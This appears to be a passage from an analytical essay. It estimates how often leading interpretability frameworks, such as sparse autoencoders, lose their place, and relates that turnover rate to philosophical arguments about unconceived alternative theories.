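Estimating a turnover rate from these dates requires an assumption about how frameworks end. The simplest is that a leading framework is equally likely to lose its place in any year, however long it has led. The rate of loss, called the hazard and written λ, is then constant, so lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m = 1/λ, and the chance that a framework still leads after t years is e^(−t/m). With a mean of ten years, a framework has a 78% chance of lasting 2.5 years and a 37% chance of lasting ten.

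Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* examines a similar projection from the philosophy of science, the argument that because many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, many current ones will too. Most versions project from the share of theories that have been rejected. If 100 fields have each changed their theory three times, they have rejected 300 of the 400 theories they have held, so they will probably reject the current ones as well. This doesn't predict when they will do so. Gerhard Schurz suggested to Fahrbach a version that projects the mean survival time of a field's theories, which is what a turnover rate requires.

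Fahrbach thinks it makes little sense to state such arguments more precisely than "most" and "some", partly because nobody has a good way of counting theories. The interpretability data largely support his view, but working through the numbers is still worthwhile because it shows which assumptions matter.

### One or two endings in about 14 years

Suppose we have observed leading frameworks for a total of T years, and k of them have ended. The probability of that record is proportional to λ^k e^(−λT), so only k and T matter. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when there is little other information, gives each value of λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to λ^(k−½) e^(−λT), which is a gamma distribution with shape k + ½ and rate T.

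The total T includes censored observations, which are lifetimes known only to exceed some length. A wave that began 4.2 years ago and still leads adds 4.2 years to T and nothing to k.

Sharkey's first wave, which studied single neurons, began in about 2012. It lasted 10.7 years if it led until *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022. The SAE wave then lasted 2.5 years if it ended in March 2025. Two endings in 13.2 years give a 90% interval for the turnover rate λ of 0.043 to 0.419 endings a year, or a mean lifetime of 2.4 to 23 years.

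If the SAE wave was still running in December 2026, there has been one ending in 14.9 years, and the interval for the mean lifetime is 3.8 to 85 years.

With one ending in 14.9 years, the simplest estimate of the mean lifetime is 14.9 years. The unfinished wave is censored, which is easy to handle incorrectly. Leaving it out would lower the estimate to 10.7 years, and treating it as if it had ended in December 2026 would lower it to about 7.5. Both mistakes make frameworks look shorter-lived than the record suggests.

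Turnover "every few years" is possible on either coding but not especially likely. The probability that the mean lifetime is under five years is 38% if the SAE wave ended and 11% if it didn't. Under the same distributions, a leading framework loses its place within the next t years with probability 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(k+½). Over five years, that probability is 55% for the next leading framework if the SAE wave ended, and 35% for the SAE wave itself if it didn't.

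The choice of prior matters a lot with so few endings. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, start from a prior proportional to 1/λ because it gives the same answer whether time is measured in days or decades. That prior fails when there have been no events, so they recommend adding one imaginary event in every case. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an event. The two intervals become 2.8 to 37 years and 5 to 290 years with no imaginary ending, and 2.1 to 16 years and 3.1 to 42 years with one.

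Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imaginary event makes low rates look unlikely, so their rule is a poor guide where there is good reason to expect a long wait. There isn't much reason to expect a long wait with interpretability frameworks, but the warning still applies to the upper ends of all these intervals, which depend more on the prior than on the data.

### Three years or ten?

A narrower question is whether the SAE wave by itself favours a mean lifetime of three years or one of ten.

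If the wave ended after 2.5 years, the likelihood of a mean lifetime of m years is (1/m) e^(−2.5/m). This is 0.145 for m = 3 and 0.078 for m = 10, which favours the shorter mean by about 1.9 to 1. If the wave has instead survived for 4.2 years, the likelihood is e^(−4.2/m). This is 0.25 for m = 3 and 0.66 for m = 10, which favours the longer mean by about 2.7 to 1.

Someone who starts by giving each hypothesis a 50% chance would end up giving the three-year mean 65% if a loss of confidence counts as an ending, and 27% if it doesn't. The history is the same under both codings. Someone who can't decide between them and averages the results gets 46%, close to the original 50%.

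### Choosing a case because it ended

People discuss the SAE episode as evidence of turnover because SAEs lost standing. If SAEs had kept it, someone looking for an example would have picked another framework. If alignment research had ten areas, each with its own leading framework and a mean lifetime of ten years, the chance that at least one framework would lose its standing within any given 2.5 years would be 92%. A writer could therefore nearly always find a recent example, even if frameworks were quite durable.

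In a related problem, Sevilla and Erdil leave the first recorded pandemic out of the count when the observation period starts with it. That pandemic was certain to be in the data, so it carries no information about the rate. If the March 2025 ending was similarly certain to be in the data, the record contains one informative ending in 13.2 years, and the interval for the mean lifetime is 3.4 to 75 years. That is close to the result for a wave that never ended.

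The correction also reverses the comparison between mean lifetimes of three and ten years. If only a framework that had ended by December 2026 could have become the example, each likelihood must be divided by the probability of ending within 4.2 years, which is 75% for a three-year mean and 34% for a ten-year mean. This gives 0.192 and 0.227, so the ending now favours the longer lifetime by about 1.2 to 1. Only the timing of the ending is still informative, and a short-lived framework would probably have ended sooner.

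Full selection of this kind is an extreme case, because SAEs were prominent enough that people would have written about their fate whatever it was. If the wave did end, the right figure is probably between 1.9 to 1 in favor of three years and 1.2 to 1 in favor of ten, which isn't much evidence either way.

Using Google DeepMind's announcement as the framework's end date adds another selection effect. If three laboratories each kept a method for ten years on average, and decided independently, the first departure would come after 3.3 years on average. Treating that departure as the end of the framework would make its life look a third as long as it is.

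The estimated lifetime of SAEs as a tool depends heavily on which laboratories are counted. Google DeepMind alone gives one ending in 1.5 years, counting from September 2023. Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, and OpenAI was still using them in December 2025. If continued use counts as survival, the three laboratories together give one ending in about 6.5 laboratory-years. That figure is probably too high, because continued use is a lower standard than continued leadership and the laboratories influence one another. But the 1.5-year figure comes only from the laboratory that moved away from SAEs.

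### What to count, and from when

Several other choices move the interval at least as much as the SAE wave's ending does.

| Coding | Endings | Framework-years | 90% interval for mean lifetime, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, with the SAE wave ending in March 2025 | 2 | 13.2 | 2.4 to 23 |
| Waves, with the SAE wave still leading in December 2026 | 1 | 14.9 | 3.8 to 85 |
| Waves, with a crisis ending each | 2 | 8.5 | 1.5 to 15 |
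| Waves, with the first starting in 1986 and the SAE wave ending in March 2025 | 2 | 39.2 | 7.1 to 68 |
| Five methods on the AI Frontiers list | 5 | 10 | 1.0 to 4.4 |
| The paradigm since 2012 | 0 | 14.9 | 7.8 to about 7,600 |

The first row ends the SAE wave at a crisis but the neuron wave at its replacement. Ending both at a crisis would mean the neuron wave lasted roughly six years, until about 2018, when Olah drew attention to polysemantic neurons. No framework would then lead for the four years before *Toy Models of Superposition*. This coding is consistent and gives the shortest lifetimes of any count of waves, but it measures how long confidence in a framework lasts rather than how long the framework takes to be replaced.

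The estimate also depends on when the first wave began. In a footnote to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey writes that it arguably began with a 1986 paper by Hinton and colleagues, who studied the weights in a network's first layer. He starts in about 2012 because people usually reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on deep networks, but he calls that cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Moving the start to 1986 triples the lower end of the interval, even though the evidence about SAEs stays the same.

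Counting tools instead of waves contributes most to the estimate of "every few years". Five methods in the decade from 2015 to 2025 would put the mean lifetime between about one and 4.4 years. This is the narrowest interval in the table because precision increases with the number of endings. But it doesn't measure how long a leading method lasts, since some of the five never led the field.

Dividing the decade by the number of methods is also wrong, because some of them overlapped. Suppose five methods were each in serious use for six years within the same decade. That would be 30 framework-years and a mean lifetime of six years, but dividing ten years by five methods gives two years.

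The paradigm has not ended, so the data give a minimum for its lifetime but no useful maximum. Sharkey thinks that what Kuhn called normal science consists partly of small shifts like these waves within a larger paradigm. If so, we would expect waves to turn over fairly quickly in a field whose basic outlook is stable, and it would be a mistake to use their turnover rate to estimate the outlook's.

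### Years or papers

Researchers did far more interpretability work in 2025 than in 2012. If frameworks fail because people test them, their failure rate should be measured against the amount of testing rather than calendar time.

Fahrbach uses this point to defend established science. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries, so at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950. The usual examples of abandoned theories, such as phlogiston, are more than a century old and come from the first 5% of all scientific work. Scientists' best theories have been almost entirely stable since then, despite far more testing.

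Interpretability has grown so fast that the choice between measuring in years and measuring in papers matters even more. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts more arXiv papers on interpretability and probing from 2025 than from the previous four years combined. If each year's papers were spread evenly, about 540 appeared during the SAE wave, from September 2022 to March 2025. The counts begin in 2021, but if no earlier year had more papers than 2021, at most about 750 appeared during the neuron wave. The neuron wave lasted more than four times as long as the SAE wave when measured in years, but at most 1.4 times as long when measured in papers.

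This weakly supports the idea that frameworks wear out because of the amount of research done on them rather than the time that passes. At the 2025 rate, 540 papers would take about ten months, so if the idea is right, the next framework could wear out within a year of taking the lead. No new framework had clearly taken the lead by late 2026, so the prediction could not yet be tested.

If a wave ends only when something replaces it, the comparison reverses, and the SAE wave is the more durable of the two when measured in papers. About 530 more papers appeared between March and December 2025, so by the end of that year the SAE wave had lasted through more than 1,000, well above the maximum for the neuron wave.

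Neither result deserves much weight. The counts include work on rival methods, and papers differ in how much testing they involve. Fahrbach says he has yet to establish the link between the amount of work and the success of theories. His defence also covers only the most successful theories, such as the atomic theory of matter, and the superposition hypothesis has nothing like that record. He accepts that pessimism may be justified in weaker fields such as clinical research, where later studies contradicted 16% of 49 highly cited results and found smaller effects for another 16%.

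Giving recent work so much weight is also a problem because most of the work in an exponentially growing field is always recent. In 2021, a year before *Toy Models of Superposition*, someone could have pointed out that the study of single neurons had survived most of the interpretability research ever done.

### Does the hazard stay constant?

Two lifetimes can't really test the constant-hazard assumption. If the SAE wave ended in March 2025, it lasted less than a quarter as long as the neuron wave. But if both waves had the same constant hazard, the later one would be at least that much shorter 19% of the time, so the difference is only weak evidence of acceleration.

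On Kuhn's account, anomalies accumulate, so the hazard should rise with a framework's age. If it rises in proportion to age, an ending after 2.5 years favours a mean lifetime of three years over ten by about 6.8 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 under a constant hazard. Survival to 4.2 years favours ten years over three by about 4.1 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1. Whether the episode is coded as an ending or as survival would therefore matter more under a more realistic hazard.

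The hazard could also fall as the field matures, if researchers agree on better tests and stop adopting frameworks that would fail them. The comparisons with baselines in 2025 were a step in that direction. If they had been routine in 2023, SAEs might have become a useful tool without ever becoming the leading framework. Fahrbach notes a related ambiguity in the history of science. If a third of fields have changed their theory once, the rest may be equally unstable and not have shown it yet, or they may have found theories that will last, and the count alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

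AI assistance has the opposite effect, since agents like those that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues could also expose a framework's faults sooner. If that doubled the hazard from now on, the chance that the SAE wave loses its lead within five years, assuming it still leads, would rise from 35% to 54%.

AI tools probably wouldn't speed up every part of a turnover equally. The field took about six years to organise around superposition after Goh wrote about it. More experiments might have shortened that delay, but people also had to read one another's work, change projects and agree on what counted as progress. AI tools may therefore shorten the time to a crisis more than the time to a replacement, in which case the field would spend more of its time without an agreed framework. The period since March 2025 looks a little like such a gap, although it is far too short to establish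 a pattern.

### From interpretability to alignment

These estimates all concern interpretability, but the claim being examined is about alignment research as a whole. In the arXiv counts, interpretability and probing made up about 17% of AI safety papers in 2025. Fahrbach points out that theory changes may be unevenly spread among fields, so instability in one field may be weak evidence of instability in another with different methods and subject matter. He suggests making the projection separately for each field.

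Frameworks in interpretability could turn over much faster than those in alignment as a whole. Suppose one in six alignment frameworks belongs to interpretability, and that these last five years on average while the others last 20. The average rate across alignment would be 0.075 endings per framework each year, equivalent to a mean lifetime of about 13 years. Interpretability's own rate would be 0.2, so someone who generalised from it would overestimate turnover in alignment by a factor of nearly three.

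It isn't clear whether interpretability frameworks really have shorter or longer lives than other alignment frameworks. Interpretability researchers can test a new method on public models within months, which should expose bad frameworks quickly. A theoretical framework that makes few testable predictions may survive longer without being any better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has lasted because it is useful for building products. Adding it to the sample would lengthen the estimated lifetime, but choosing it because it survived would repeat the selection error in the opposite direction.

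"Alignment frameworks are replaced every few years" could also mean either that each framework lasts a few years or that some framework in the field is replaced every few years. If the field had ten areas and each area's frameworks lasted ten years on average, about one framework would be replaced each year. Reports of frequent upheaval would then be accurate, even though any particular framework would still have a good chance of lasting the decade.

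A fair sample would have to include frameworks regardless of what became of them. Mizrahi's *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* offers a partial model. He objects that philosophers chose the standard list of abandoned theories to make a point, so he searched three Oxford reference works for terms such as "theory" and "entity" and drew 40 theoretical posits at random from 1,046 entries. Scientists still accepted 32, such as enzymes and photons, and had abandoned three, including the ether. The status of the other five was debatable.

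The random draw is an improvement, but modern reference works probably give more space to ideas that survived, even though Mizrahi notes that his sources also cover discarded ones such as phlogiston. His sample also shows what share of posits were abandoned but not how long each lasted, so it can't provide a rate. An entry such as "covalent bonds" is also much narrower than a framework.

A better estimate for alignment would start from lists made at the time, such as reviews of the field from 2016 or 2018, and follow every framework on them forward. Before looking at the outcomes, the investigators would need to decide what size of framework to count and what qualifies as an ending. They would treat frameworks still in use as censored observations, and date an ending by when most researchers in an area left, not when the first laboratory did. Having several people code the cases separately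 would help, since Sharkey's and Cammarata's histories show how far two well-informed people can differ.

Such a study would need many more endings than interpretability can supply. With 20 endings in 100 framework-years, the 90% interval for the mean lifetime would run from about 3.5 to 7.3 years, which is narrow enough to rule out a mean of three years or of ten. If frameworks last about ten years, observing 20 endings would take around 200 framework-years, such as 20 areas followed for a decade. Alignment research probably did not have 20 areas with distinct leading frameworks in 2016.

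## From turnover to the probability of an unconceived alternative

A turnover rate gives the chance that a leading framework loses its place within some number of years, but its successor might be an idea that researchers already had. The rate therefore can't tell us the chance that the right framework is one nobody has thought of yet. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much weight to give theories that nobody has formulated. They don't discuss SAEs, so applying their arguments to interpretability is an extrapolation.

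### Why Bayesian reasoning needs a catch-all

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a theory after some evidence E has come in:

P(Tᵢ | E) = P(Tᵢ) P(E | Tᵢ) / [P(T₁) P(E | T₁) + … + P(Tₖ) P(E | Tₖ)]

P(Tᵢ) is the theory's prior, its probability before the evidence. P(E | Tᵢ) is its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The sum in the denominator has to cover every possible theory. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list all the possible theories.

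The usual remedy is to end the list with a catch-all hypothesis. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, credits the term to Abner Shimony and describes the hypothesis as "none of the above". Adding it makes the list complete, but someone now has to assign a prior and a likelihood to a hypothesis with no content of its own.

The catch-all's likelihood is harder to estimate than its prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superposition hypothesis starts at 40%, Cammarata's account of neurons at 20% and the catch-all at 40%. A new result has a probability of 0.3 under superposition and 0.6 under the neuron account. If its probability under the catch-all is 0.1, superposition ends at 43% and the catch-all at 14%. If its probability under the catch-all is 0.9, superposition ends at 20% and the catch-all at 60%. Salmon called this likelihood "totally intractable" because the catch-all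 contains theories that later scientists will discover, so estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

Little of the other advice about the prior is numerical. Shimony held in *Vindication* that every seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a probability high enough that it could win acceptance by the end of an investigation. This limits the catch-all's prior. If ten serious proposals each need at least 5%, the catch-all can have at most 50%. Salmon reports that Shimony also wanted the catch-all's prior to be fairly high, because experience shows that science is difficult and that the correct theory has often been one nobody had conceived.

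John Earman described a newly conceived theory as "shaved off" the catch-all, taking its probability from there and leaving those of older theories unchanged. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease that becomes a possible cause of a patient's symptoms. Earman wasn't satisfied with this account. If each new theory takes half of what is left, a catch-all of 40% falls to 20%, then 10%, then 5%, and later theories start with less and less probability. A field that produced many bad ideas would then seem to be running out of undiscovered ones.

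Salmon avoided the problem by comparing theories in pairs. Dividing one theory's formula by another's cancels the denominator, which contains the catch-all. In the invented example, superposition and the neuron account are equally probable whatever we assume about the catch-all. The comparison is enough for choosing between theories, but it doesn't give the probability of the catch-all itself.

Salmon treated priors as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed. His view is more useful here because it makes a field's track record a reasonable basis for estimating a prior.

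### Stanford's induction

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill suggested that a theory's success in explaining the facts is weak evidence for it, since there are probably a thousand other possible explanations that human minds cannot conceive. Pierre Duhem later made the same point about light, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. An experiment might rule out the theory that light is a stream of particles, but this would prove that light is a wave only if no other explanation were possible.

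Salmon describes an observation that neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain. In the 1830s, David Brewster, who favoured the particle theory, pointed out that a gas can absorb light of one precise colour while letting through light of almost the same colour. The explanation turned out to depend on the structure of atoms, which helped overthrow classical physics. Physicists in Brewster's day had good reasons to prefer the wave theory to the particle theory, but those weren't equally good reasons to believe it. Similarly, evidence against superposition need not make the neuron account probable, because both can lose probability to the catch-all.

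Kyle Stanford turned this kind of worry into an argument from history, which he restates in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015). Scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of scientifically serious theories that differed fundamentally from the ones they accepted and were reasonably well confirmed by the evidence they already had. He infers that today's most successful theories probably have unconceived rivals of this kind too.

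The older pessimistic induction projects the failure of past theories onto present ones. Its critics can answer that today's theories are far more precise and successful than the ones that failed. Stanford thinks his version is harder to dismiss because it projects past scientists' failure to imagine alternatives onto present scientists. It seems much less plausible that today's scientists are better at imagining alternatives than their most inventive predecessors.

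The rivals must be serious. Philosophers can always construct an alternative that fits the same evidence, for example by supposing that powerful beings manipulate our experience, but Stanford regards this as ordinary scepticism with no special relevance to science. He argued in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that it is enough if scientists repeatedly hold theories whose unconceived rivals fit the existing evidence equally well, even if further evidence could rule those rivals out.

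Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that a community might succeed where individuals fail, and that scientific communities are now much larger and better connected. Stanford answered that these communities would have had to improve enough to consider nearly all the serious alternatives, and that in some ways they have got worse. Unlike the wealthy amateurs of earlier centuries, professional scientists depend on their colleagues' approval for jobs and grants. He cites a 1977 experiment in which referees gave higher ratings to manuscripts that agreed with their own theoretical views. He also cites Kevin Zollman's models of idealised scientific communities, where a greater flow of information speeds up agreement but makes premature agreement on a mistaken view more likely.

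Interpretability only partly fits this picture. Researchers often publish on blogs and forums without waiting for referees, which removes one of the obstacles Stanford describes. But results also spread quickly, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the field put too much work into SAEs, which is what Zollman's models would predict.

Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Stanford has not shown that present theories are likely to have unconceived alternatives. His objection holds at least for interpretability, because someone in neuroscience or machine learning may have thought of a theory that the people building SAEs didn't pursue.

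Another possible difference is who proposes the theories. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes Stanford as locating the problem in "our cognitive constitutions or faculties". His historical record covers only human scientists, so it would be a poorer guide if AI systems came to propose theories as well as test them.

### Converting a rate into a probability

If the hazard is constant and a leading framework lasts m years on average, the chance that something displaces it within h years is

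1 − e^(−h/m)

For five years, this is about 0.81 if m is 3 and 0.39 if m is 10. To get the chance of displacement by a new idea, multiply by s, the share of successors that nobody had formulated when researchers adopted the old framework:

s × (1 − e^(−h/m))

| Share of successors that are new | Five-year probability if m = 3 | Five-year probability if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 0.39 |
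| Two thirds | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| One third | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| One tenth | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The share of one third is illustrative, as are the others. Nobody has measured this share for interpretability, let alone for alignment, and it affects the result more than the lifetime does. Shortening the mean lifetime from ten years to three roughly doubles the result, while raising the share from one tenth to two thirds multiplies it by almost seven. The five-year displacement probabilities estimated from the interpretability record are 55% if the SAE wave has ended and 35% if it hasn't. Multiplying these by a share of one third gives 18% and 12%.

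These figures cover only the first displacement. If frameworks last three years on average, several displacements could happen in five years, and any of the successors might bring in a new idea. The chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−sh/m), provided that every successor has the same hazard and the same chance of being new. With a share of one third, the chance over five years is 0.43 for a mean of three years and 0.15 for a mean of ten.

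The formula has the merit of committing its user to a date. Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, complains that pessimists predict the replacement of present theories without saying when, so nobody can blame them for a false prediction. Someone who says in December 2026 that the SAE wave still leads and has an 81% chance of losing its lead within five years could look badly wrong in December 2031.

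However, this product is not the probability of the catch-all. As h increases, the chance of displacement approaches 1 and the product approaches s, whatever the mean lifetime. The turnover rate therefore affects how soon the next successor arrives, but not whether it will be new. A new successor can also be wrong, and a wrong framework can lead for decades because nobody finds the right one, as the wave theory of light did for most of the nineteenth century.

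The share also counts ideas conceived after the old framework was adopted, whereas the catch-all covers only ideas that nobody has yet. If parameter decomposition took over in 2028, it might count as new relative to 2022, when the SAE wave began, but it would not count as unconceived in 2026, because Bushnaq and colleagues had already published it. For a framework that has led for some years and attracted rivals, the formula will therefore tend to overstate the chance that the next successor is an idea nobody yet has.

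### Which of the successors were new?

Researchers were already using most of the methods that gained support as SAEs lost it. They trained linear probes, prompted language models and matched single neurons to concepts before SAEs became popular. Parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights, and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, are more plausibly new.

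Even these have familiar ingredients. Mathematicians have long written tables of numbers as sums of simple pieces, and OpenAI's 2023 project already used a language model to describe neurons. The number of new ideas we find therefore depends on our standard, from hardly any if every ingredient must be new to a great many if any new combination counts. Stanford's argument has the same difficulty. *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* points out that the relevance an unconceived alternative must have is not precisely defined.

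At face value, two of the five are new, or 40%. If the five were a random sample of successors and every share were equally likely beforehand, the 90% interval would run from 15% to 73%. But they aren't a random sample, because an idea from 2026 has had little time to gain ground, and a list of ideas that have gained ground will favour older ones. None of the five has clearly taken the lead either, so they are at most candidate successors.

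Stanford is concerned with rival theories, so his standard gives a different list. Linear probes, prompting and natural language autoencoders are ways of reading or controlling a model, and researchers can use them without taking a position on superposition. That leaves parameter decomposition and the neuron account. The central idea of the neuron account, recursive generalization, dates from 2021, before the SAE wave began. Parameter decomposition is newer, but it allows for superposition, so it may not be different enough from the old theory to qualify.

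Superposition displaced the study of single neurons in 2022, the one replacement that most historians of the field would accept. It is also hard to classify superposition as new or already conceived. Sharkey traces the hypothesis to a blog post that appeared after the wave of single-neuron work began, but he finds a similar idea in neuroscience from before the wave. The share of new successors among completed replacements is therefore zero if an idea from a neighbouring field counts as an earlier conception, and one if it doesn't.

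This record suggests that interpretability researchers have neglected existing ideas at least as often as they have failed to imagine new ones. Both failures leave a field with the wrong framework, but Stanford's induction concerns only ideas that nobody has had. Researchers can find neglected ideas by reading more widely or retesting old methods with better tools. A high turnover rate caused by neglect would therefore be little reason to raise the probability of the catch-all hypothesis.

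### Whether usefulness is evidence of truth

SAEs lost ground mainly because other methods were more useful. It isn't obvious that this should count against the theory behind them.

The failures of SAEs arguably should lower the probability of the superposition hypothesis. Realists already infer a theory's approximate truth from its success, and *Theory Change and Degrees of Success* (Fahrbach, 2011) defends that inference. If success raises a theory's probability, the rules of probability require failure to lower it. It would also be too convenient to credit the superposition hypothesis for the successes of SAEs and blame only the tool for the failures.

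But the two effects can be very unequal. With the invented numbers used earlier for the lost comparisons, a single loss lowers the probability of the hypothesis only from 50% to 47%, while a single win would raise it to 67%.

A false theory can even be the more useful one. Salmon separates a theory's confirmation from its economic virtues, using the Earth's orbit as an example. The orbit slowly turns, and general relativity corrects the Newtonian rate by 3.8 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers still use Newton's theory for such purposes, although it is strictly false, because the error is tiny and the theory takes far less computation. A prompt that steers a model better than an SAE may likewise be an easy way to get a result without being a guide to how the model represents things.

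So a failure counts more heavily against a theory when the theory firmly predicted success. Superposition gave only a loose reason to expect an SAE to beat a linear probe trained on thousands of labelled examples. It gave a stronger reason to expect a good enough dictionary to find the same basic units each time. The failures in the seed and dictionary-size experiments are therefore stronger evidence against it, although those results also depend on the training method.

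The same distinction applies to the conversion formula. When the formula is used to estimate the probability of an unconceived theory, m should be the average time until researchers replace a theory. Using the average time until they switch to a more convenient tool will make the estimate too high.

### Objections to projecting past failures

Fahrbach defends established science by arguing that it has grown so much that most scientific work is recent, and that the most successful theories have survived this work. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls this a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege. Realists who accept that older theories failed, despite being successful by the standards of their day, need a reason to think the newest ones are different.

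The outcome of this argument hardly matters for interpretability, because the superposition hypothesis lacks the long record of successful predictions that Fahrbach's defence requires. Someone can agree with Fahrbach about atoms and still consistently give a high probability to an unconceived alternative to superposition.

Mizrahi's objection to hand-picked examples weakens a projection from SAEs more than it weakens Stanford's argument. A posit that has survived can itself be an alternative that earlier scientists missed, so Stanford's argument can stand even though most of Mizrahi's randomly chosen posits had survived, which seems to favour the realist. Photons were among the survivors, yet nobody in Brewster's day had conceived of them in the modern sense, though Newton's particles of light were a forerunner. A random-sampling test of Stanford's claim would pick accepted theories from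 different dates and check whether a serious rival that the evidence at the time already supported turned up later. Nobody appears to have done this for interpretability.

The breadth of the sample also matters. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes Stanford's induction as covering every domain and period of science. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, argues that the global form of the pessimistic induction commits a statistical error and undermines itself. He thinks that if such arguments have a future, it is in local versions, such as the one based on recent doubts about the reliability of medical research.

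A projection confined to interpretability is local in this sense, so it does not use eighteenth-century chemistry as a guide to language models. But it rests on one or two completed waves, while the medical version rests on dozens of highly cited studies. Adding cases from older sciences would enlarge the sample, but it would require assuming that theorists in those sciences were about as likely to miss alternatives as people working on a technology that changes every few months.

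Realists also reply that a new theory often keeps much of the old one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. This reply works fairly well for interpretability. Linear probes still read properties off directions in activation space, and parameter decomposition still splits a network into sparse parts. A framework that nobody has thought of yet could keep both of these ideas and make much of today's research reusable. The catch-all would then have been strictly correct, because no existing proposal was entirely right, even though several were right about a good deal.
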